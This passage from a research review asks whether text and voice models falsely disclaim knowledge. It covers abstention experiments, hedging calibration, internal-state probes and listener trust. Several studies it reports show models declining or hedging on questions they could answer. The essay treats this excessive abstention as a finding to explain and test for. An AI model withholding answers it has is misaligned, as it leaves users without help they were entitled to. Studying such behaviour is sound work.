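The name of the option hardly affected how often models abstained. "I don't know" worked as well as "Unknown", and the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstention, and that models may have learned the outward form of abstaining without connecting it to real uncertainty.

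The wording of the prompts weakens this inference. When the researchers added a third option, they also changed the instructions to ask whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined ("uncertain" in FOLIO). They kept that wording in the "Cerulean" version, where "Cerulean" was the only label left for an undetermined conclusion, so choosing it was a reasonable response to the prompt. A cleaner test would ask only "true or false" and add "Cerulean" to the list of options.

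The third option also makes the problems harder. A model choosing between true and false can assume that the facts settle the matter. When "undetermined" is also possible, the model has to work out whether they do, and if it can't find a proof, it may reasonably conclude that there isn't one.

"Unknown" in this test is therefore a claim about the problem. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult for them or because the facts were insufficient. For 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions, the models answered that the facts were insufficient. Those answers were wrong, but they weren't modest in the way that an assistant's "I'm no expert on baking" is, because they didn't claim that the model lacked knowledge or ability.

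### What the models could answer when they had to

Ling and colleagues next returned to the problems on which the models had abstained. They told the model that it had answered "Unknown", that the problem could be solved by reasoning, and that it had to choose true or false. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is well short of full knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of the problems and guesses the rest. The share it gets right is then

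*a* + (1 − *a*)/2,

and if that comes to 0.66, *a* is 0.32. By this estimate, which is the researchers' own, the models knew about a third of the answers they had withheld, or about 11 of every 100 answers in the whole test.

Ling and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound, but it could be too high. The models had a second try and a strong hint that the problem had an answer, so they may have worked out some answers they didn't have the first time. Failing to find a proof is also evidence for "false" once "Unknown" is ruled out, so a model that guesses on that basis should be right more than half the time.

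The results ranged from 52.5% right to 83.4%, depending on the model and the problem set. The lowest figure was for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which was also where a model abstained most. It abstained on 69.4% of the problems but got 61.9% right when it didn't have the option. Ling and colleagues present this as the clearest single case against real uncertainty, but 61.9% is not far above guessing on a true/false test. By the same formula, the model knew only about 24% of the answers and would have had to abstain on 76% to avoid guessing, so its abstention rate was reasonable.

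Overall, the models were right on about 91% of the problems they chose to answer and 66% of those they had declined. They abstained too much, but they did so more when they were likely to be wrong, so their abstentions don't meet the strict test for performed humility.

The exact figures may not apply to the models people use. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that ran them on its own machines, and they report that this made the models perform very differently from the public versions.

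### Signs of an answer inside the model

The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer, so Ling and colleagues could check whether the reasoning had already reached the right conclusion. They used a separate language model that judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. When the final answer was "Unknown", the reasoning pointed to the right answer 40.6% of the time.

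Another 37.4% pointed to the wrong answer, which weakens the impression that the model was solving problems and then withholding the solutions. Of the reasoning that pointed to either a right or a wrong answer, 52% was right, which the researchers acknowledge is no different from an even split. Without the third option, the figure for the same problems was 58%, so the option seems to have affected the reasoning as well as the final answer.

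One published example shows how the count can mislead. The facts imply that Jack is human, and they state that he is either a human or a phone. The model had to judge the conclusion that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which is false because he can't be both a human and a phone. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing in the facts forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues treat this reasoning as having reached "false", but the model never ruled out the iPhone, so "uncertain" follows from what it wrote. In another example, the model completed a proof when "Uncertain" wasn't an option, but when it was, the model gave up before it had an answer to withhold.

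The researchers also examined the inside of an open model with the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adjusts a list of numbers representing the text so far. After the last layer, a final step turns those numbers into a score for every word the model could produce next. The logit lens applies this step after each earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. For example, a model might answer "unknown" when asked for the capital of France. If "Paris" scores highest in the middle layers and "unknown" overtakes it only near the last layer, the model probably computed the answer and then replaced it.

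Ling and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B: one that had only been pretrained, one that had also had supervised instruction tuning, and one that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They measured how much including "Unknown" as an option increased each layer's preference for that word over "proved" and "disproved". Most of the increase came in the last 8 of the 33 layers. At the final layer, it was 11.7 on a logarithmic scale for the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 for the pretrained version and 0.6 for the reinforcement-learning version.

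This is good evidence that supervised instruction tuning strengthens the tendency, at least in one small model, but much weaker evidence that the model had the right answer. Ling and colleagues tracked the score for "Unknown" but did not read a true or false answer from the middle layers, and they say they are only inferring that the answer survives there. A late rise in the score would also be unsurprising if the model were really unsure, because it selects a word in the last layers.

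Instruction tuning greatly increased abstention in the two smallest of four Gemma models but made little difference in the two largest. The large models still abstained, because the versions with only pretraining abstained more as they got bigger.

A model can also answer as if it knows something when its internal state indicates that it doesn't. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) found that text models' internal states indicate whether they know about a person or thing. The models still gave specific details about unfamiliar people and things, even when the researchers offered them a correct but more general alternative.

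### From logic to facts

Logic problems are a poor substitute for questions about baking or medicine. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. On questions from medical licensing exams, the closest of their tests to expertise, the models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time. The models abstained about as often on the logic problems when the researchers labelled the answers A, B and C, so the lettered format doesn't explain the low rate on the exam questions.

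Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, found far more abstention on harder multiple-choice questions. They gave eight recent models 194 questions drawn from the findings of Arctic research papers, with "I abstain from answering" as an option. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, and the three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49%. So even capable models can abstain heavily on multiple-choice questions. But Wilcox and colleagues did not make the models answer the questions they had declined, so the results don't show whether the models knew the answers. Many of the abstentions may have been justified, because a finding from a single Arctic paper is obscure.

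Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, required answers to factual questions with no list of options, so lucky guesses should have been rare. Moon tested 12 versions of open text models with three to eight billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, they abstained on 4% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 54%, and also stating a scoring rule that gave credit for abstaining raised it above 90%.

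One of these models, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions under such a rule. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right. It had therefore declined about 155 questions that it could answer, along with more than 300 that it couldn't.

### What the results mean for the four views

The first view, that the hedging is accurate, can only be partly right for text models, because they decline some questions they can answer. Most of their refusals still look justified, and a voice model that knows less than its text counterpart would have more reason to decline.

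The evidence most strongly supports the view that developers are responsible. A single line in Moon's prompt raised abstention from 4% to 54%, and instruction tuning strengthened the tendency in Olmo. The second view, that the manner comes from human writing, gets some support from the smaller rise in the Olmo version that was only pretrained.

The fourth view's claim that models rarely withhold what they know no longer holds in general, but it may still be true of everyday use. People don't usually give a voice assistant the option of answering "I abstain", and without that option Moon's models abstained on only 4% of questions.

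All these studies counted abstentions, not disclaimers followed by an answer, so the exact behaviour in the bread exchange is untested even in text.

### A matched test for voice models

Voice models need a test that asks them the same questions in typed and spoken form. The questions should be open-ended, mostly easy, and drawn from several subjects, with short, checkable answers. True/false questions are unsuitable because a guess is right half the time. Multiple-choice questions that include "none of the above" are no better because, as Nesterenko and colleagues point out, offering that option is itself a hint.

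The tester should use recordings of human speakers, since synthetic speech can make a cascaded system look much better at admitting ignorance than it is. The typed and spoken questions also have to go to the same model for the comparison to be valid. Open speech models such as Qwen2.5-Omni accept both, but ChatGPT may send them to different models. The tester could check for misheard names by asking the model to repeat the question at the end of each exchange.

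The tester needs to ask each question twice, once without mentioning doubt and once requiring an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. They let text models mark questions as unanswered, then repeated those questions with an instruction to always answer. When the first prompt was more cautious, the models declined more often but were hardly better at choosing which questions to decline.

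A voice test should require the model to answer every question, including those it answered freely. It should also ask each question several times, because a model's answers can vary between tries and a single correct answer after a disclaimer might be luck.

The requirement should also be worded neutrally, such as "Give your best answer, even if you're unsure", and given in a new conversation, because earlier remarks can change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply attributed to the assistant reduced abstention by 31.9 points in the text model Gemma, while a user who insisted on a claim raised it by 41.3 points in gpt-oss. That user was asking the model to confirm the claim, so the added abstentions may simply have been replies that it couldn't.

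The tester would run every test with delegation on and off, recording what the background model returned and when. The tester could also give the voice model a correct result and see whether it still disclaims knowledge. If it does, a lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

Finally, the tester would vary the persona prompt. One version could be plain, another could describe a modest character without mentioning doubt, and a third could add a rule against guessing. All three should ask for replies of the same length, because developers often want voice assistants to be brief, and in one of Moon's comparisons a line asking for brevity cut abstention from 20% to 9%.

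Two forms of question, two levels of pressure to answer, two delegation settings and three personas make 24 combinations. With 300 questions, that is 7,200 replies for a single try at each. The views predict different results:

| View | Disclaimed questions when an answer is required | Speech compared with typing | Delegation on | Different persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging is accurate | Often wrong | More disclaimers, mainly where speech causes errors | Fewer disclaimers | Little change |
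| Manner learned from people | Mostly right | More disclaimers if the model learned from recorded conversation | Little change | More disclaimers from the modest character |
| Developers' training and instructions | Mostly right | Similar, unless speech has its own training or rules | Perhaps more disclaimers while waiting | More disclaimers from the rule against guessing |
| False modesty is rare | Few such questions | Few disclaimers in either | Few disclaimers | Few disclaimers unless the prompt calls for them |

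The second and third views will be the hardest to separate. If the disclaimers continue under every prompt, the cause is probably in training, but the model could have learned them from ordinary human writing or from the developer's example replies. To find out which, the tester would need copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Some open text models come with such copies, but GPT-Live does not.

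With an open speech model, the tester could also use the logit lens while the model disclaims knowledge. Sternberg and colleagues used it to look for unspoken answers, such as "London", in speech models that had heard the beginnings of simple factual sentences. In the model with the clearest signal, the right completion was among the ten highest-scoring words in at least one layer for about 42% of the sentences. Finding the answer this way during a disclaimer would suggest that the model had it, but failing to find it would mean little, since the method missed most answers even in these simple sentences. Sternberg and colleagues also warn that the lens shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

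### The nearest speech studies

No published speech study appears to combine all these conditions, but a few include some of them. Nesterenko and colleagues varied whether the model was allowed to decline, but they typed all their questions.

In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to text models in writing and to voice systems aloud. Of the 1,000 short factual questions, GPT-5 answered 48.3% correctly in text, and OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime answered 27.4% correctly in speech. These are different models, and GPT-5 could search the web, so the gap can't be attributed to speech alone. When GPT-realtime and Google's voice model failed, they were less likely than the average system to end without a final answer, which fits the fourth view. Qwen2.5-Omni was more likely to do so. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the questions with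 an answer required, but their graders could mark a question as not attempted, so the same data could be used to count spoken abstentions.

Lin and colleagues also built a system that resembles delegation, in which GPT-5 worked out the answer and a faster model put it into speech. This system got 59.1% right on competition mathematics, while GPT-5 alone got 74.8% in text. They attribute much of the loss to the speaking model. An assistant can evidently have the right answer in the background and fail to pass it on for reasons other than false modesty.

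*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) has the closest matched comparison of typing and speech. It kept the spoken question the same, gave the model an instruction in either text or synthetic speech, and measured how easily misleading feedback swayed the model. On mathematics problems with strongly misleading feedback, the score for being swayed rose from 2.19 with text to 14.43 with speech for GPT-4o-Mini, and from 3.23 to 14.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. If hearing an instruction makes a model more deferential, it might also make the model more likely to disclaim what it knows, but the study did not measure disclaimers.

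## Do expressions of doubt follow the model's chance of being right?

An assistant may be right to sound unsure of an answer it has, as long as it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Text models do this, but usually only weakly.

### Scoring doubt

Researchers often measure calibration error, which is the average gap between how sure a system sounds and how often it is right. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's share of all the answers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give the formula for *n* answers in groups *B*₁ to *B*ₘ:

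error = Σ (|*B*ᵢ| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*ᵢ) − confidence(*B*ᵢ)|.

Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right and hedges 40 of its answers regardless of whether they are right. Listeners take the hedged answers as 60% sure and the other 60 as 90% sure. Both groups are 90% right, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12, all of it underconfidence.

That number can't show whether the hedges carry information. For this, researchers use another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the wrong one carries more doubt, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means the doubt is no help in telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Here are both measures for the three assistants in the 100-question example, assuming that listeners read hedges in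 the same way:

| Assistant (90 of 100 right in each case) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt tells nothing | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Doubt informs | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Excessive but still informative | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The equal errors are a coincidence, but they show why calibration error alone isn't enough to detect performed humility. The error also depends on the listeners. If they learned to treat every answer from the first assistant as 90% sure, its error would fall to zero, but its hedges would still be useless. People also disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how sure various sentences sounded, and only about a quarter fell within one standard deviation of the average among their most careful raters.

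### Hedges in ordinary answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted the hedges that five open text models used without being asked to. The models answered 142 factual questions, each both in full and with the key name removed. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time and an unhedged one 40.2% of the time. The models were still more likely to hedge wrong answers after adjustment for differences between questions and between models. The hedges therefore carry some information, so they aren't performed humility in the strict sense. But the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, mainly because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

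Removing the key name from a question should have made the models much less sure. They sensibly asked for clarification about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1%. Yet they hedged those wrong answers only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers had told the models to be concise, which may have suppressed hedging. The coding was also less reliable than it looks, because the two raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged. They reached perfect agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

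Tao and colleagues tested whether a simple request improves matters. They trained a small model on their ratings to turn a sentence into a confidence score, then compared answers to plain questions with answers from models told to hedge when uncertain. These are some of their results on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| Model | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, told to hedge | Calibration error, plain question | Calibration error, told to hedge |
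|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

AUROC here counts an abstention as zero confidence, while the calibration error excludes abstentions. GPT-5-mini's AUROC of 0.76 may therefore come more from well-chosen refusals than from hedges. On an easier set of questions, where it had less reason to refuse, its AUROC was 0.54.

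Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need prompting to put it into words. That conclusion fits Claude Sonnet 4 very well and GPT-5 badly. When they asked GPT-5 to give its confidence as a number, its AUROC was 0.72, so it had useful information about its own accuracy that its wording did not reflect. Claude Sonnet 4's wording did track its accuracy, but its numbers were about as good as chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. A tester therefore can't find out how a voice assistant expresses doubt by asking it for a percentage.

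GPT-5's expressions of doubt matched its chance of being right much more closely when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering. Voice systems often cut reasoning to reply quickly, so their hedges could be less informative than those of the same model in text, even when their answers are just as good.

Developers can also train this skill. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the small text model Qwen3-8B on sentences whose level of doubt matched how much its own repeated answers varied. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on ordinary search questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on the harder SimpleQA questions.

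### Accuracy and the model's own confidence

How much a model hedges can match its accuracy, its intrinsic confidence, or both. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and never hedges, its wording matches its confidence but not its accuracy. If it always explains correctly that cold slows yeast but begins with "maybe" each time, its wording matches neither.

*MetaFaith* measured how well the confidence that 16 text models expressed matched their intrinsic confidence on ten sets of questions. A judging model scored how decisive each claim in a reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then had the tested model answer the same question 20 more times and calculated the share of new answers that supported each claim. A reply's score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and support. The score penalizes too much modesty and too much confidence equally. A claim that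 sounds half sure (0.5) but is supported by all 20 answers scores 0.5, and so does a flat claim that half of them support.

The researchers averaged these scores so that every level of intrinsic confidence counted equally. Without instructions about doubt, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. They often expressed no doubt even when their repeated answers varied greatly, so they erred mostly toward overconfidence. The best of four simple prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

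Those gains don't necessarily mean that the models place their hedges better. If a model's confidence covers the whole range, it scores 0.5 by this formula when it states everything flatly and 0.75 when it makes every claim sound exactly half sure. Hedging every claim equally would therefore score higher than any of the averages achieved with the simple prompts. Most of the correlations *MetaFaith* reports between decisiveness and confidence were also close to zero. The main exception was the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.65, while the instruction-tuned version was at −0.09. This fits the view that further training weakens the connection, but the correlations are between averages for whole sets of questions, and a similar pair of Qwen models differed very little.

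Methods designed to make confidence match accuracy can make the wording worse by this measure. When the researchers applied two of them, scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If it says "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, people will think it too modest, but someone who has learned its habits could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan tested this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They told each model to hedge when uncertain, then calculated its average intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing each hedge.

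A phrase's average was a fair guide to the model's confidence on new questions of the same kind, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On other kinds of question, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different phrases also had similar averages, so "probably" and "possibly" might mean nearly the same thing. In most models, the phrases ranked in roughly the same order across sets of questions, but this was often because flat statements ranked consistently against hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the flat statements, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether one of these models hedges seems to be a much better guide to its confidence than which hedge it uses.

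They also tried a prompt that encourages a model to reflect on its own confidence, an approach that improved scores by up to 61% in *MetaFaith*. In all four models they tested, the prompt made the phrases harder to tell apart by confidence. This would be expected if some of *MetaFaith*'s improvement came from more hedging in general.

One of their results does suggest performed humility. In the plots they present as representative, the more confident a model was when it used a phrase, the larger the gap tended to be between its confidence and how decisive the phrase sounds to people. A phrase can hardly sound too strong when confidence is already high, so a large gap there mostly means that the phrase sounds too weak. Some models therefore seem to hedge statements that they would repeat every time. But a model can repeat a false statement every time, and Liu and Cohan had asked for hedges,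 so this isn't evidence of needless doubt in ordinary use.

Abstentions follow confidence loosely too. Moon told models to answer only if their chance of being right was above a given threshold, and separately asked how sure they were. On average, they answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points in the format that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

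Counting doubtful phrases without checking confidence can mislead. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) reports twice as much "performed hesitancy" in 75 essays by language models as in human essays. The label depends only on wording, such as remarks about how complex a subject is, and Bakhshi's prompt asked the models, but not the human writers, to "engage honestly with uncertainty". The result shows that models can produce a lot of this language, but it does not show that they had no doubts.

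### A direction for doubt inside the model

Researchers can also change how doubtful a model sounds by altering its internal state. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had three open text models of seven or eight billion parameters answer trivia questions several times. Another model scored how doubtful each answer sounded. The researchers then selected the questions that drew the most and least doubtful answers.

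At each layer, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each question. They averaged the states for the doubtful group, did the same for the confident group, and subtracted the second average from the first. After scaling, the difference gives a direction *r*. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it to the internal state *h* while the model answered:

*h* ← *h* + α*r*.

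A positive α made the answers sound more doubtful, and a negative one made them sound less so. The direction found with one set of questions also worked on two others, so it isn't specific to particular facts. It comes from the model's state before it has written any of its answer. An opening disclaimer could therefore depend on the type of question, whether or not the model then has trouble answering it.

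Ji and colleagues compared the uncertainty that models express in words with their semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers all mean the same thing and high when their meanings vary. The wording followed the models' real uncertainty only loosely. The correlation averaged about 0.3 in the three small models and 0.60 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

They next added doubt wherever a model's semantic entropy was higher than its verbal uncertainty. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident false answers fell from 32.4% of replies to 22.3%, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, so more of the false answers became refusals than hedged answers. Mistral's refusals nearly tripled, from 7.8% to 21.2%, and its correct answers fell by about two percentage points.

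Doubtful wording doesn't have to come from uncertainty about the answer, since the researchers could add doubt without telling the model anything new about the question. Training or a persona prompt could in principle have the same effect on questions a model can answer, and the model would then be performing humility. In this experiment, though, the researchers added the doubt themselves. Before they intervened, the models usually answered confidently or refused, and rarely hedged. The loose correlation is also compatible with overconfidence, which the researchers set out to correct.

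They did not report removing doubt from answers that a model was sure of, which would be a more direct test. If an open speech model disclaimed knowledge when asked easy questions, a tester could subtract the direction and ask again. If the model then disclaimed less often and stayed as accurate, that would show that its doubt was separate from its ability to answer.

Such a test should measure semantic entropy on answers the model gives when it is required to answer. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten has low semantic entropy, because all ten replies mean the same thing. It would then look certain while expressing doubt, as a model performing humility would, even though it may not know the answer.

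### Losing confidence under criticism

Disagreement can also cause doubt during a conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked the text model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could control whether it agreed with Gemma. They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

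A perfectly rational answerer would use Bayes' rule. If it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as this rule allows, leaving it 0.30 too low on average. Even when the researchers described an adviser as right only half the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer if its initial confidence had been below about 77%. Agreement, by contrast, raised its confidence by nearly the right amount.

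When Gemma's first answer was visible to it, the model kept that answer much more often. It was overconfident by 0.21 without advice, and by about 0.09 even after disagreement. A voice assistant normally has its earlier replies in the conversation, so this condition is closer to a real call and gives less reason to expect excessive doubt.

A model that hedges after losing confidence in this way isn't performing humility, because its intrinsic confidence has actually fallen. Suppose an assistant correctly explains why a caller's dough is rising slowly, the caller replies, "My neighbour says it's the flour", and the assistant says it might be wrong. The hedge could accurately report the assistant's confidence and still understate its chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues measured probabilities and did not score the wording of answers, so their results don't show whether Gemma would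 have hedged.

### Doubt in audio models

Models that take in sound can have useful information about their own errors. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and another open model, Audio Flamingo 3, on questions about speech, music and other sounds. They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty, including semantic entropy over ten sampled answers and asking the model whether its own answer was correct.

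On four tests of general understanding and reasoning, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.54 to 0.72 for an estimate based only on the probability of the words. If a speech model's hedges followed its semantic entropy, they would probably be much more informative than the unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues found in text models, although the questions were different. But measuring semantic entropy by sampling ten answers would often take too long in a live call, so a developer would need a quicker estimate or a model trained to hedge when its semantic entropy is high.

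Asking the model about its own answer was less dependable. On a test for sounds that weren't in the recording, this method scored 0.71 for the larger Qwen model, 0.55 for the smaller one and 0.44 for Audio Flamingo 3, which is worse than chance. But it scored 0.89 for Audio Flamingo 3 on a test that included unanswerable questions. Using repeated answers can fail too. Qwen2-Audio, for example, confidently answered unanswerable questions nearly every time. The estimates also don't distinguish a model that misheard the recording from one that heard it correctly but didn't know the answer.

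Kuan and colleagues did not score hedges, and no published study appears to have compared hedging in spoken and typed replies from the same model. We therefore don't know whether people hear more doubt from a voice assistant than they would read from its text counterpart, or whether the spoken doubt predicts errors better or worse. To find out, a tester could calculate AUROC separately for the words of the typed replies, the words of the spoken replies, and the sound of the voice.

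Tao and colleagues point out that current methods miss many vocal signs of doubt. Besides pauses and rising intonation, these include more variable pitch, according to research that Martins and colleagues cite. Text experiments offer slight evidence that fillers could be useful. When *MetaFaith* allowed five models to use filler words to show uncertainty, the match between wording and confidence improved by 0.02 to 0.08 over a basic request to express doubt. Nobody has tested whether a voice model's spoken "um" matches its confidence as well.

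### What an imperfect hedge is worth

Defenders of hedging can reply that a hedge doesn't have to be well calibrated to be useful. Duan, Liu and colleagues found in *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* that models' doubtful phrases carry a useful signal even though models and people use them differently. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study would also have helped a listener judge how likely an answer was to be right. The models were right on about 56% of the questions they answered overall, 36% when they hedged and 60% when they didn't.

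But those were hard questions, and hedging at the same rates would be almost useless on easy ones. Suppose a model gets 98% of baking questions right and still hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones. About 96% of its hedged answers would be right. The model would still hedge more often when it was wrong, but its hedges would be of no practical use to the man with the slow dough.

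## Do listeners reward a modest voice?

A hedge that doesn't help the man whose dough is rising slowly might still please him. Preference training would encourage needless hedges if people liked them, and discourage them if people preferred a confident assistant.

Liking, trust and reliance need separate measures. People who like an assistant want to use it or prefer it to another. People who trust it believe it is competent and accurate, and people who rely on it act on what it says. The man might find "I'm no expert" charming, believe the assistant understands yeast, and still phone a baker. In a small test of 26 people, *PaperTrail* (2026) found that notes tracing a text model's claims to their evidence lowered trust but did not significantly change reliance. Preference training responds mostly to liking, because raters choose between replies and seldom have to act on them.

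### Doubt on the page

The most detailed evidence on hedges comes from text. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some people worked without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's replies and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

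One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to accuracy.

| Measure | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
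|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
| Participant's own answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system and less likely to agree with it, but it hardly changed their general belief in its competence and honesty. The impersonal hedge had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with no hedge. People who saw the first-person hedge also answered more questions correctly, which is unsurprising because half the system's answers were wrong. People without AI answered the most questions correctly.

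Most participants took the hedges seriously. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it had trouble answering the question. This guess was reasonable but wrong, because the hedges were random. A few suspected that the system wanted to seem more human or avoid liability, or that its developers had programmed it to add caveats to medical answers. Eight questions were evidently too few for most people to notice that the hedges were uninformative.

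Wording can have a much larger effect when people have little else to go on. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual speakers very hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on replies with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The researchers report that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, so an assistant doesn't have to boast to win people's reliance.

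In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm completely sure it's" 92%. The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large differences are informative.

### What a voice adds

A system can seem more accurate because it speaks. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. They all read its replies on a screen, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice rated the chatbot as more human-like and its information as more accurate, although the words were the same.

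The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The researchers did not vary hedging or test speech without text. If the result carries over to voice assistants, people would find them slightly more credible than a text model giving the same answer. A justified hedge would then be more useful in speech, but nobody has tested whether it offsets the effect of the voice.

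Listeners also judge what a speaker knows from timing and intonation. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded people responding to general-knowledge questions and had listeners judge how likely each speaker was to know the answer. When the speaker gave an answer, a long delay or a rising tone made listeners think the speaker knew less. When the speaker said "I don't know", a long delay had the opposite effect, because it sounded as if the answer was on the tip of their tongue.

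Brennan and Williams confirmed the effect of delay by editing the recordings to have pauses of one or five seconds. Compared with silence, filling a pause with "um" or "uh" lowered ratings for answers and raised them for non-answers. A voice assistant that waits five seconds for a background model and then says "I don't know" may mislead users into thinking it nearly had the answer, when the delay came from the software.

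Synthetic voices can produce similar impressions. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, 2022), 35 people rated synthetic sentences on a scale from very hesitant to very confident. The researchers varied pitch, speed, and whether and where an "uh" appeared. Fast, low-pitched speech without an "uh" sounded most confident, and slow, high-pitched speech with an "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. The "uh" had the largest effect. Every sentence began with "I think", so the same hedge could sound quite sure or very doubtful depending on the delivery.

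Sounding confident generally helps a speaker. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* reports that people thought an actress knew less when her speech was hesitant, whatever gestures she made. *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* found that hesitation affected whether people judged a sentence true, perhaps because they took it as a sign of how certain the speaker was.

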